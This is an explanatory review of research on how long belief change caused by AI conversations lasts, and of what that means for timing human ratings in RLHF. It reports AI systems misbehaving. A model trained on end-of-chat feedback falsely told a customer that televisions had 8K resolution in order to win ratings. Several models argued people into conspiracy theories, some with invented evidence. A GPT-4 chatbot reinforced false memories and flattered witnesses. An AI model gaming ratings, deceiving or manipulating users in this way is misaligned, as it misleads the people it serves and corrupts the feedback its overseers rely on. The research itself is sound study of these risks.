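# How long AI-induced belief change lasts, and when people should rate AI outputs

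## Follow-up surveys and human ratings: the background

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, can change a person's beliefs in a conversation of about ten minutes. Researchers measure these changes in randomised experiments, and some survey the same people again weeks or months later to see how much of the change remains. Companies that build chatbots also ask people to rate what a model writes, then train it to produce more of what they rate highly. People usually give these ratings right after reading. A text that has persuaded the rater may get a high rating for that reason alone, so anyone who relies on ratings has reason to care how quickly the effect fades.

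### The persuasion experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of the participants to a three-round conversation in which the model argued against their theory, and the other 40% to a similar conversation about a neutral topic. Afterwards, all participants rated their statements again.

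The 40% form the active control. People's answers drift between two ratings even without argument, because they reread the statement, think again, or get bored. Chatting with an AI for eight minutes may also change their answers. These influences apply to both groups, so the difference between the groups isolates the effect of persuasion. In the first of the two main studies, belief fell by 21.4% in the treated group and by 1.0% in the control group. The immediate effect, adjusted for starting beliefs, was a gap of 16.8 percentage points.

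Some experiments add a comparison group that never talks to an AI. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking conversations in the days after two attacks, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One comparison group debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions, and another read a list of 15 sourced facts about the attack. After the Kirk killing, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.5 points relative to the pet debate and by 6.5 relative to the list. Only the comparison with the pet debate measures an immediate effect in the sense used here. The comparison with the list measures how much a conversation adds to reading the facts.

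Political experiments usually measure how much people agree with a position rather than whether they think a claim is true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated a policy stance on three 0 to 100 items before and after a chat, and were compared with people who had talked to ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The statistical model predicts the second rating from the first rating, the issue and the group. It includes the first rating because people differ from one another far more than a chat moves any of them. A supporter may start at 90 and an opponent at 10, and accounting for that spread makes a shift of a few points easier to detect.

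In the follow-up, researchers ask the same people the same questions again without repeating the conversation. OpenAI used this design to test whether its model's voice could shift party preferences among more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the effect of AI conversations was 0.8% a week later. OpenAI waited until people had completed the follow-up before debriefing them with material that included audio clips for the opposing side. An earlier debrief would have exposed them to counter-persuasion before their preferences were measured again.

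### Retention

Retention expresses what is left as a share of what was there at the start:

R(t) = effect at time t / immediate effect

An effect of 10 points that shrinks to 4 after a month has a retention of 40%. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) used the same ratio across 18 survey experiments unrelated to AI and found that 44% of the average effect remained after ten days. He preferred this ratio to the older practice of saying that an effect "persists" or "does not persist" based on whether it is still statistically significant. In one study he discusses, an argument raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points ten days later, when about half the participants returned. The later effect was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71, so significance alone could not show whether the effect had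 disappeared or fully persisted.

Both effects in the retention ratio have to come from the people who answered the follow-up. Suppose half of a sample shifts by 20 points and the other half by 4, so the immediate effect in the whole sample is 12. If only the second half answers the follow-up and nobody has changed their mind since, the later effect is 4, and dividing 4 by 12 wrongly suggests that two thirds of the persuasion has faded. The immediate effect among those who returned was also 4, so the correct retention is 100%.

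Even a correct R describes the group as a whole, not each person in it. Coppock gives an extreme case in which half the sample changes its beliefs at once and then reverts, while the other half changes only later. The average effect is the same at both times, so R is 100%, even though no one kept a changed belief between the two measurements.

Published estimates of how much belief change persists after conversations with AI vary widely. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no significant loss after two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the change in political attitudes remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues later measured 14% retention after five to ten months.

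### What can distort a follow-up

Some participants don't return for the follow-up survey. Costello, Pennycook and Rand lost 14% of their participants. Costello, Rabb and colleagues lost 16% of the believers in their Kirk experiment after one month and 42% of those in their Trump experiment after two. Attrition biases the comparison little if the same sorts of people leave both groups, but trying to persuade people can itself make some of them leave. During the first session of the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking group, compared with 3 in the pet-debate group and none in the fact-list group. The debunking group was only about twice the size of each of the others, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap.

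A simple check is to assume the worst, or something close to it, about people who skipped the follow-up. Costello, Pennycook and Rand set all of them back to their starting belief and still found an effect of 12.7 points. The check is conservative for a researcher who claims that an effect lasts, but it favors one who claims that effects fade, because it assumes that the effect faded completely for everyone who skipped the follow-up. It is also not quite the worst case. If some of these people ended up more convinced of the conspiracy than before the conversation, the true figure would be lower still.

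This method also needs a starting value, so Costello, Rabb and colleagues could not use it on their follow-ups, which asked about conspiracy theories other than the one discussed. For the same reason, their results do not measure retention as defined above. The researchers instead gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who had dropped out. In the Kirk experiment, this weighting shrank a 3.3-point reduction in general conspiracy belief to 2.3 points, which was no longer statistically significant. They then computed Lee bounds, a method that trims extreme answers from the group with the higher return rate until the two groups' rates match, once from the top of the scale and once from the bottom. These bounds put the reduction between 1.1 and 5.7 points, and the margin of error around that range included zero.

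Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Coppock mentions this as one possible reason why effects fade, since the pressure to please is strongest right after the treatment. If 4 points of a 12-point effect come from demand and the other 8 are real, a follow-up that finds 8 points gives a retention of 67%, even though none of the real change has faded. Memory could make effects seem to last longer than they do, if people recall their earlier answer and repeat it. Coppock varied the layout of the answer options in some of his follow-ups, and in one study showed half the sample an extra opinion piece, but neither changed the results much.

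A separate literature examines how large demand effects are. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, argued that online surveys are robust to them and tested the claim on more than 12,000 participants. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite that work as evidence that demand effects are not a meaningful problem in anonymous online studies. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise concludes that their potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an effect still present after months is hard to attribute to people saying what researchers want to hear. This is a fair argument about the part of an effect that lasts, but it doesn't cover the part that fades. For that part, the case against demand effects rests on the general evidence that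 they are small.

The last problem is that R becomes very imprecise when the immediate effect is close to zero, because it divides one uncertain number by another. Among Coppock's experiments, one with newspaper opinion pieces had a retention of 52% with a standard error of 3 points. Another, which reminded people of their national or ethnic identity, had a retention of 99% with a standard error of 114 points, which is compatible with the effect disappearing or doubling. It helps to read R alongside the effect in points. Sometimes R can't be calculated. OpenAI's system card reports the immediate effect of AI conversations as 65% of the effect of human conversations, which can't be compared with the 0.8% effect it reports a week later.

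### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from a model that can already answer requests. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one, or they give a single answer a score. No staff of raters could judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts the raters' verdict from the text. For comparisons a common choice is a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

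P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer. Equal scores mean an even chance that a rater prefers A, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of raters should prefer it. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predicted preferences match the recorded ones as well as possible. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. Both methods train the main model towards what raters preferred.

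What the developer wants, though, is quality, and a rating only stands in for it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the point for advice. Whether advice was any good depends on what happens after the user acts on it. A rater at the end of the conversation has to forecast that, and the forecast rests on beliefs that the model's own words have just shaped. As a rough sum:

rating = quality + persuasion lift + noise

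The persuasion lift is the part of a rating that comes from an answer's power to convince rather than its quality. Treating a rating as the sum of quality and persuasion lift is a simplification. Sound answers also convince people, so a rater being persuaded doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

The lift in ratings may hardly matter when there is little optimisation. If a developer draws two answers and keeps the better-rated one, quality will often decide. If the developer draws ten thousand, the winner will be near the maximum on everything that can raise a rating, and flattering the product may be an easier way to achieve that than describing it accurately. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once someone optimises for it. Liang and colleagues observed this in a simulated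 shop, using a large language model in place of human raters. As training on end-of-conversation feedback continued, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the trained model claimed that two of the three on offer had it when none did.

### Three times to ask

Suppose that customer buys the television. On Monday evening, she finishes the chat pleased to have found an 8K set within her budget. She rates the advice five out of five, which is an immediate rating. On Thursday, before the television has been delivered, the shop asks her again. She has had time to think, and perhaps to wonder why the price was so low, but she hasn't seen the television yet, so her answer is a reflective rating. The following Monday, the television is on her wall, and it is not 8K. Any rating she gives the chatbot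 now is an outcome rating.

By Thursday, the person has only had more time to think since the first Monday, but by the second Monday they have learned a new fact. The effects of time and new information are easy to confuse because people usually have to wait to learn new facts. An experiment can separate them. Liang and colleagues had real people use a model trained on immediate feedback. The average rating was 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the chat and fell to 2.65 once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Both ratings came from the same session, so the drop was due to the new information rather than a delay.

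It is harder to say whether waiting alone removes the part of a rating that comes from persuasion. If the persuasion lift faded the way a changed belief does, the lift left in a rating after time t would be R(t) times the original lift. At the retention measured for conspiracy beliefs, Thursday's rating would be as inflated as Monday's, and so would one given two months later. At the 14% measured for political attitudes, most of the lift would be gone, but only after five to ten months, when the customer may remember little of the advice she is supposed to judge. The lift in a rating also may not fade at the same rate as a belief change.

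## Conspiracy beliefs: changes that held for two months

The best evidence that an AI-induced belief change can last for months comes from 774 Americans whom Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited online in January 2024. They took part in the first of the paper's two main studies, the only one with follow-ups. Before the conversation, they all rated their belief in their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher, with an average of about 84.

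Before its first reply, GPT-4 Turbo received the participant's explanation and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" that person to stop believing the theory. This let it address the specific evidence the person found convincing, such as signs of a second shooter in the Kennedy assassination. The three rounds took 8.4 minutes on average. Control participants talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

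The immediate effect was 16.8 points, and some participants stopped believing their theory. After the conversation, 27.4% of treated participants rated their theory below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The second study, with 1,553 believers, addressed a possible flaw in the first. Participants in Study 1 had rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before naming their own, which may have influenced their choice. The researchers dropped that questionnaire and also blocked pasting to make it harder to submit text written by a chatbot. The effect was 12.3 points. People who called their theory extremely important to their worldview also changed their minds, but only by about 6 points. Study 2 is good evidence for the immediate effect, but all of the paper's evidence on durability comes from Study 1.

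### The ten-day and two-month surveys

Participants rated the same statement again at both follow-ups. Two months after the conversation, the treated group's average rating differed by 0.03 points from its average right after the conversation. The margins of error rule out a shift of more than 2.7 points at either follow-up. Belief in the treated group had initially fallen by about 18 points, so at most about 15% of that fall could have faded.

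This test compares treated people with their own earlier ratings, but whether the effect lasted also depends on the control group. If believers who never heard a counterargument also became less sure over two months, the effect of the conversation would have shrunk, even though treated people's ratings stayed the same.

The paper allows a comparison of the treated and control groups on a related outcome, belief in other popular conspiracy theories that participants had endorsed at the start. Right after the conversation, this belief had fallen by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group, a gap of 6.1. Two months later the gap was 5.3, roughly 88% of its original size. But the margin of error for the later gap runs from 2.3 to 8.4 points, so the share that truly remained could be well under half.

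The control group's belief in these theories fell even though nobody had argued with them about the theories, probably because of regression to the mean. The analysis only included theories that a person had rated above 50. Some of those ratings were higher than the person's usual opinion, and a second rating tends to be closer to that opinion.

Attrition was also higher than the 14% in the paper's robustness check suggests. According to the methods section, about 16% of participants had dropped out after ten days and 32% after two months, with nearly equal rates in the two groups. If the missing 32% had all gone back to their starting belief while everyone else kept the full 16.8-point effect, the average effect would be about 11.4 points, a little below the 12.7 that the researchers calculated but still large. Treated participants who dropped out had started with about the same level of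 belief as those who stayed, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the conversation had persuaded both groups equally.

### What later debunking studies add

Dollman (2025) presented *Debunkbot Analysis* as a replication, but his data came from a public website the researchers had set up, not from their experiment. Among visitors who completed the conversation and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change their rating and 17% became more certain. The site had no control group, so it's unclear how much of this was due to the debunking and how much was ordinary variation between two ratings. Visitors chose to test themselves against a debunking bot, and 68% of those who stated a party preference leaned Democratic. The slider also started at 50, so someone who clicked through without touching it counted as unchanged. The analysis shows that individual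 responses vary a lot, but it includes no later survey, so it doesn't test the two-month result.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants rated a belief before and right after a two-round chat with GPT-4o. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points, and other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by about 5. Telling participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI made no significant difference. This study didn't measure durability either, so it's unclear whether thinking a correction came from an expert or an AI affects how long it lasts.

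*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, tests durability more directly. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some had a debunking conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an active control group discussed working from home. The immediate effect was a 13.1-point drop in belief. Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 participants returned and rated the same statement again.

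Rabb and colleagues report that 49% of the effect was still there a month later. This figure is a regression coefficient, not the retention ratio. It estimates, across all returning participants, how much of a person's immediate change remained at follow-up. Someone whose belief fell by 20 points during the session would, on average, be about 10 points lower at follow-up than someone who started at the same level and didn't move. Slider errors pull the coefficient down. If a participant means to choose 80 but drags the slider to 75, the regression treats the slip as a 5-point change that later disappeared.

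The change looks more durable in the treated group's averages. Belief started at 82.3, fell to 67.4 after the conversation and was 70.3 at follow-up, so 80% of the original fall remained. According to the researchers, the effect shrank mostly because belief in the control group drifted down during the month. Their main account doesn't give the size of that drift in points. As a hypothetical example, if the control group had slipped by 5 points while the treated group ended 12 below its starting level, the gap would be 7 points, or 53% of the immediate effect.

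In their simpler comparison of ratings at follow-up, the groups' beliefs still differed significantly, so the conversation had an effect that lasted for more than a month. But the result is a reason to be careful about claiming that nothing fades, because the treated group's average can stay stable while the effect shrinks.

In their experiments on unfolding events, Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether people who had talked with the debunking model about the first attempt on Donald Trump's life would be less suspicious about the second. Two months after the first attempt, another gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Among the 270 believers who returned, the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high in the debunking group as in the two comparison groups combined. The odds of expecting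 the truth to stay hidden from most people were also about half as high.

In the Kirk experiment's follow-up, the researchers asked participants about a mass shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. The groups differed by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers suggest that this may be because fewer people held conspiracy beliefs about the church shooting. The debunking group's lower score on general conspiracy beliefs did not hold up after the researchers adjusted for attrition.

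Costello, Rabb and colleagues also applied the regression method to the Kirk data. They estimated that 12% of a person's change in belief about Kirk's death carried over to the church shooting, and 19% to other popular conspiracy theories. These figures are low, but people could still have fully kept their new view of Kirk's death. The two experiments therefore provide weak evidence that debunking spreads to new theories, and no evidence about how long the original change lasted.

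### When the model argues for the conspiracy

In all the experiments so far, the model argued against poorly supported beliefs. For the 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand hired a professional fact-checker, who judged 127 of the 128 claims the model made in a sample of the conversations to be true and the other misleading. The experiments did not test whether a change towards a false belief would last as long.

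Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75. The researchers told a model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they also allowed it to invent evidence.

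The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Its arguments for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and its arguments against one lowered belief by 12.1. These changes are measured from participants' starting ratings because there was no control group that discussed something else. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive and argued for conspiracies just as readily. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among participants who talked to it.

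Participants whom the model had tried to convince of a conspiracy then received a correction. They read that the AI may have used false information, then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

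The correction clearly worked, bringing belief below baseline, but the earlier arguments for the conspiracy may still have had some influence. People in the first experiment who had heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 points below their starting belief, a drop about 6 points larger than the corrected group's. That difference could also arise because the correction targeted particular false claims, while the debunking model could argue against the whole theory.

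This kind of correction may also be less effective when a model misleads people without lying, because there are fewer false claims to rebut. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracies under this rule, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context.

Participants gave all three belief ratings in the same session, and the paper reports no later survey. It shows that people can be talked out of a new false belief minutes after they acquire it, but not how long they would have kept the belief without the correction or whether the correction lasted. An uncorrected belief could also distort people's ratings of the AI for as long as they hold it, and participants did rate the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than those against.

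### Why researchers rarely measure how long false beliefs last

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues corrected everyone in the pro-conspiracy group before they left, because the experiment had deliberately exposed them to potentially false claims. This protected participants, but it also meant that nobody left with the uncorrected belief, so a survey of the same people two months later would measure how well the correction had held.

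When a debunking experiment persuades someone that the moon landing was real, researchers have no ethical need to correct that belief before following up two months later. The long follow-ups on conspiracy beliefs therefore come from changes towards accuracy, and applying their results to changes towards false beliefs would be a guess.

One argument for that guess is that models moved average belief by similar amounts in both directions. Another is that people can't easily check an AI's claims in the middle of a conversation, so if they retain what seemed like good evidence, false evidence might last as well as true evidence. But the averages might not stay similar for two months, because news reports, search results and skeptical friends can later contradict a false belief. In the first pro-conspiracy experiment, large immediate changes were also more common among people who heard the case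 against a theory: 16% of them moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

Researchers could measure how long a false belief lasts by delaying the correction. OpenAI delayed its debriefing by a week in its voice experiment, but that experiment concerned party preferences, which aren't true or false in the way a claim about vaccines is. A participant who leaves with a false belief about vaccines might act on it before the follow-up. A second survey of people who have already received a correction would be easier to justify. It would show whether the false belief returns, but not how long it lasts if nobody challenges it.

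### False memories after one week

Some false beliefs, such as a wrong detail about a video, are harmless enough to leave uncorrected for a while. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute recording of an armed robbery. They then played Pac-Man for a few minutes before the researchers assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups answered 25 questions about the robbery, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

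One group answered questions in an online form. Another got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which responded to each answer. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the GPT-4 chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. The control group skipped this stage.

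Everyone then took a 25-question memory test, and again about a week later. Leaning towards "yes" on any of the five false details counted as a false memory. Chan and colleagues describe no correction between the sessions, and only six people failed to return. The table gives the average number of false memories per person and the differences from the control group, calculated from those averages.

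| Group | Right after | One week later | Gap to control, right after | Gap to control, one week later | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 | – | – | – |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 81% |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 64% |

Chan and colleagues emphasize that the number of false memories in the GPT-4 group stayed constant. This matters for a police interview, where a witness who misremembers the robbers' car is as wrong a week later as on the first day. But the control group's false memories almost doubled, so the gap between the groups shrank to 64% of its original size. As in the study of antisemitic theories, the effect shrank mainly because the control group changed, while the treated group hardly did.

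The first memory test may have caused some of this catching up. It included questions about false details, such as whether participants had seen a robber with a tattoo, when none of the robbers had one. The control group first came across these details in the test, and a week later some of them may have remembered them as part of the video. If so, the 64% partly reflects a flaw in the comparison, and a comparison with a control group that had never seen the false details might have shown a larger lasting effect.

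The percentages are also imprecise. With about 50 people per group, the published standard deviations imply a margin of error of 0.4 to 0.5 false memories around each GPT-4 gap. The data can't show whether false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot fade more slowly than those from the scripted chatbot, but they suggest that a substantial part of the effect lasts for a week. Confidence in false memories followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 3, it went from 1.02 to 1.12 in the GPT-4 group and from 0.48 to 0.68 in the control group.

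A false memory of a stranger's car is only roughly comparable to a false belief about vaccines or an election. Participants had no earlier opinion about the robbery, no friends who would argue with them about it, and little chance of seeing the video again. People who come to believe a conspiracy theory about a public event can look up the event soon afterwards, and what they find may strengthen or undo the belief.

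## Political attitudes and donations: changes that shrank over months

Someone who changes their mind about a tax or a presidential candidate will soon hear more about the subject from the news, relatives and campaigns. In three sets of experiments on political persuasion by AI, most of the immediate effect had gone when researchers followed up. They followed up the first set after one month, the second after slightly more than a month, and the third after five to ten months.

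### One month: British policy issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. In the first, participants rated a policy stance before and after a chat, with a follow-up a month later. The retention figures are for GPT-4o, one of 13 models in that experiment.

In the first of the experiment's two rounds of conversations, the model argued for one of ten stances taken from opinion polls. In the second, the researchers drew on a pool of several hundred issues. After a month, 36% of the effect remained from the first round and 42% from the second. Both figures include only people who answered both surveys, so they fit the definition of retention used here. Their similarity suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the ten original issues.

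Talking with GPT-4o changed attitudes by 2.94 points, or 41%, more than reading a 200-word message it had written. This implies that the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. With around 40% of the conversation's effect retained after a month, about 4 points would remain.

Participants received a debrief at the end of the first session, which may have led some to discount what the model had told them. Without the debrief, more of the effect might have lasted.

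In The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of the research, said that around half of the change remained after a month in Britain and one third in the United States. The published British figures are closer to two fifths, and the American figure needs more explanation.

### More than a month: the 2024 US election

The American figure comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). They recruited more than 2,300 Americans in late summer 2024, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, so the follow-up took place during the presidential campaign.

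Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy issue or personal trait that mattered most to them and explained their views on it. An AI system that could search the web used these answers to argue for one of the candidates over three rounds of conversation.

This experiment had no active control. Lin and colleagues instead compared people who heard the case for Trump with those who heard the case for Harris. Right after the conversation, the two groups were 3.0 points further apart than their starting preferences would predict. Because the groups were pushed in opposite directions, this gap combines the effects of two conversations.

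The "one third" that remained is a regression coefficient, like the 49% in the study of antisemitic theories. For candidate preference it was 0.34, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.44. About 16% of participants didn't return, and when the researchers assumed all of them had gone back to their starting rating, the coefficient fell to 0.25.

Lin and colleagues chose this regression because an effect that has partly faded is hard to detect. They ran simulations with 400 combinations of settings, and some of the effect survived in all of them. The regression gave a significant result in 85% of the combinations, while directly comparing the groups at follow-up did so in 41%.

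But in the simulation, only the conversation changed participants' ratings during the first session, whereas real ratings also contain slider errors. An error right after the conversation lowers the coefficient, while an error before it raises the coefficient. Suppose a participant means to choose 60 before the conversation but drags the slider to 55, then chooses 60 right afterwards and again a month later. The conversation didn't persuade her, but the regression counts a 5-point change that lasted completely.

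A coefficient of 0.34 doesn't show that a third of the persuasion lasted. If the conversation had no effect and the errors in both ratings were equally large, the coefficient would be about 0.5.

The direct comparison avoids this problem, because random assignment spreads the errors evenly across the two groups. By this measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained. The remaining effect was less than one point on the scale and not significantly different from zero.

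The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, and here the results of the two methods differ more sharply. Right after the conversation, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group, and at follow-up it was still 3.0 points higher. The share choosing Trump was initially 2.2 points higher in the pro-Trump group, but only 0.04 points higher at follow-up. Yet the regression coefficient was higher for the Trump vote (0.63) than for the Harris vote (0.50). The follow-up gaps have margins of error of about 2.5 points, so they are too uncertain to show that one effect lasted and the other didn't. They are still a good reason not to read the coefficients as the share of each effect that lasted.

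*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, cites the remaining third as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential. The Harris vote result gives the commentary's argument some support, but the candidate preference data are compatible with either a modest lasting effect or none.

Lin and colleagues also looked at whether changes lasted better in some people than in others. At follow-up, they asked participants how closely they had followed election news and what they remembered of the conversation. Neither made a clear difference. The coefficient for candidate preference was 0.17 higher among people who remembered something, but the margin of error ran from −0.05 to 0.40. Among Harris supporters, changes in the stated likelihood of voting lasted slightly better in those who followed the news closely, but the researchers found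 no such pattern for the other outcomes.

The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). In Canada, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, GPT and DeepSeek models argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Some participants in each country talked with a model instructed to avoid facts and evidence. The Polish experiment also included versions that the researchers call "non-personalized" and "non-specific".

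With the standard instructions, each side's model moved preferences about 5 points from where participants had started, leaving the opposing groups roughly 10 points apart, more than three times the American gap. Without facts, preferences moved only 2.0 to 2.5 points in Canada and 0.4 to 1.9 in Poland. The larger effect under the standard instructions would have made retention much easier to measure, but Lin and colleagues report a follow-up only for the American experiment.

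### Five to ten months: AI and human persuaders

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with human persuaders in studies that began in October 2025. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy stances in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking with a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. The top performers in the last three groups could win up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by providing information.

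In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone to a follow-up. About 69% of the participants in these three experiments, 2,782 people, rated their attitudes again. The typical delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the third.

In the conversations covered by the follow-up, AI's effect fell from an immediate 12.9 points to 1.9 points (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (margin of error −1.1 to 1.9), so it was no longer detectable.

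Retention was therefore 14% for AI and 5% for humans. These figures are too imprecise to show that persuasion by AI lasts longer. Even if the immediate effects were known exactly, the margins of error would allow retention of 3% to 26% for AI and anything up to 26% for humans.

The researchers could measure AI's lead over humans more precisely, because that comparison doesn't depend on the much smaller control group. The lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 2.4. AI had a larger effect to begin with, so it would still be ahead if both effects had faded at the same rate. If both had kept 14% of their original size, the lead would be 0.8 points, which is within that range.

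The human figures are also averages across very different persuaders. Ordinary online workers had an immediate effect of 4.7 points, while elite debaters reached 9.7 after coaching. The average of 0.4 points at follow-up doesn't show how much of the elite debaters' effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the original experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, but did not preregister the follow-up. They did reuse the preregistered statistical models, replacing the immediate ratings with the later ones, which left them less room to choose an analysis that would give a particular result. Still, the margin of error for AI's remaining effect comes close to including zero, so the finding that any of the effect lasted would be more convincing if a preregistered follow-up confirmed it.

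Attrition is less of a concern for the comparison between AI and humans, because people returned at similar rates after both kinds of conversation. AI's lead also held when the researchers reweighted the returning sample and when they calculated bounds for uneven dropout. By a rough calculation, AI's average effect relative to the control group would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9 if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original attitude.

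Most participants also had more than one conversation, with about four per person across the three experiments. These were usually on different issues, but some people discussed the same issue in more than one experiment, so their later attitudes could reflect several conversations, possibly with both AI and human persuaders.

### Donations after four and a half months

Attitude ratings don't show what people will do. A referee noted in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that Lin and colleagues had found a lasting effect on stated preferences but had not measured behavior, such as turnout or donations. Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment.

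In the experiment, 2,888 participants each talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or a neutral AI, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with an uncertainty interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

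About four and a half months later, participants who returned received another £1 and made a new choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that choice. Claude's lead was 1.4 pence, with a margin of error from −2.2 to 5.0, so the original lead may have disappeared, or up to about a third of it may have remained.

This follow-up measured later giving rather than asking people to rate the same attitude again. A participant might still believe everything Claude told her about the charity but feel that she has already done her part. Another might have forgotten the conversation but still donate out of habit. The conversation didn't measurably change later giving, but this result doesn't show whether people's beliefs about the charity changed back.

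For a fundraiser, the first donation may matter more anyway. The charity keeps that money even if the donor's enthusiasm disappears the next day.

The table shows the results of the three research programmes. Effects are in points on a 0 to 100 scale, except for donations, which are in pence.

| Study | Model | Issue | Delay | Immediate effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, first round | GPT-4o | Ten British policy stances | 1 month | About 10 | 36% |
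| Same experiment, second round | GPT-4o | Wider range of British policy stances | 1 month | Not calculated separately here | 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | AI system with web search | Harris or Trump | Over 1 month | 3.0 between opposing groups | 26% in the direct comparison, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | Several frontier models | Ten British policy stances | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 14% |
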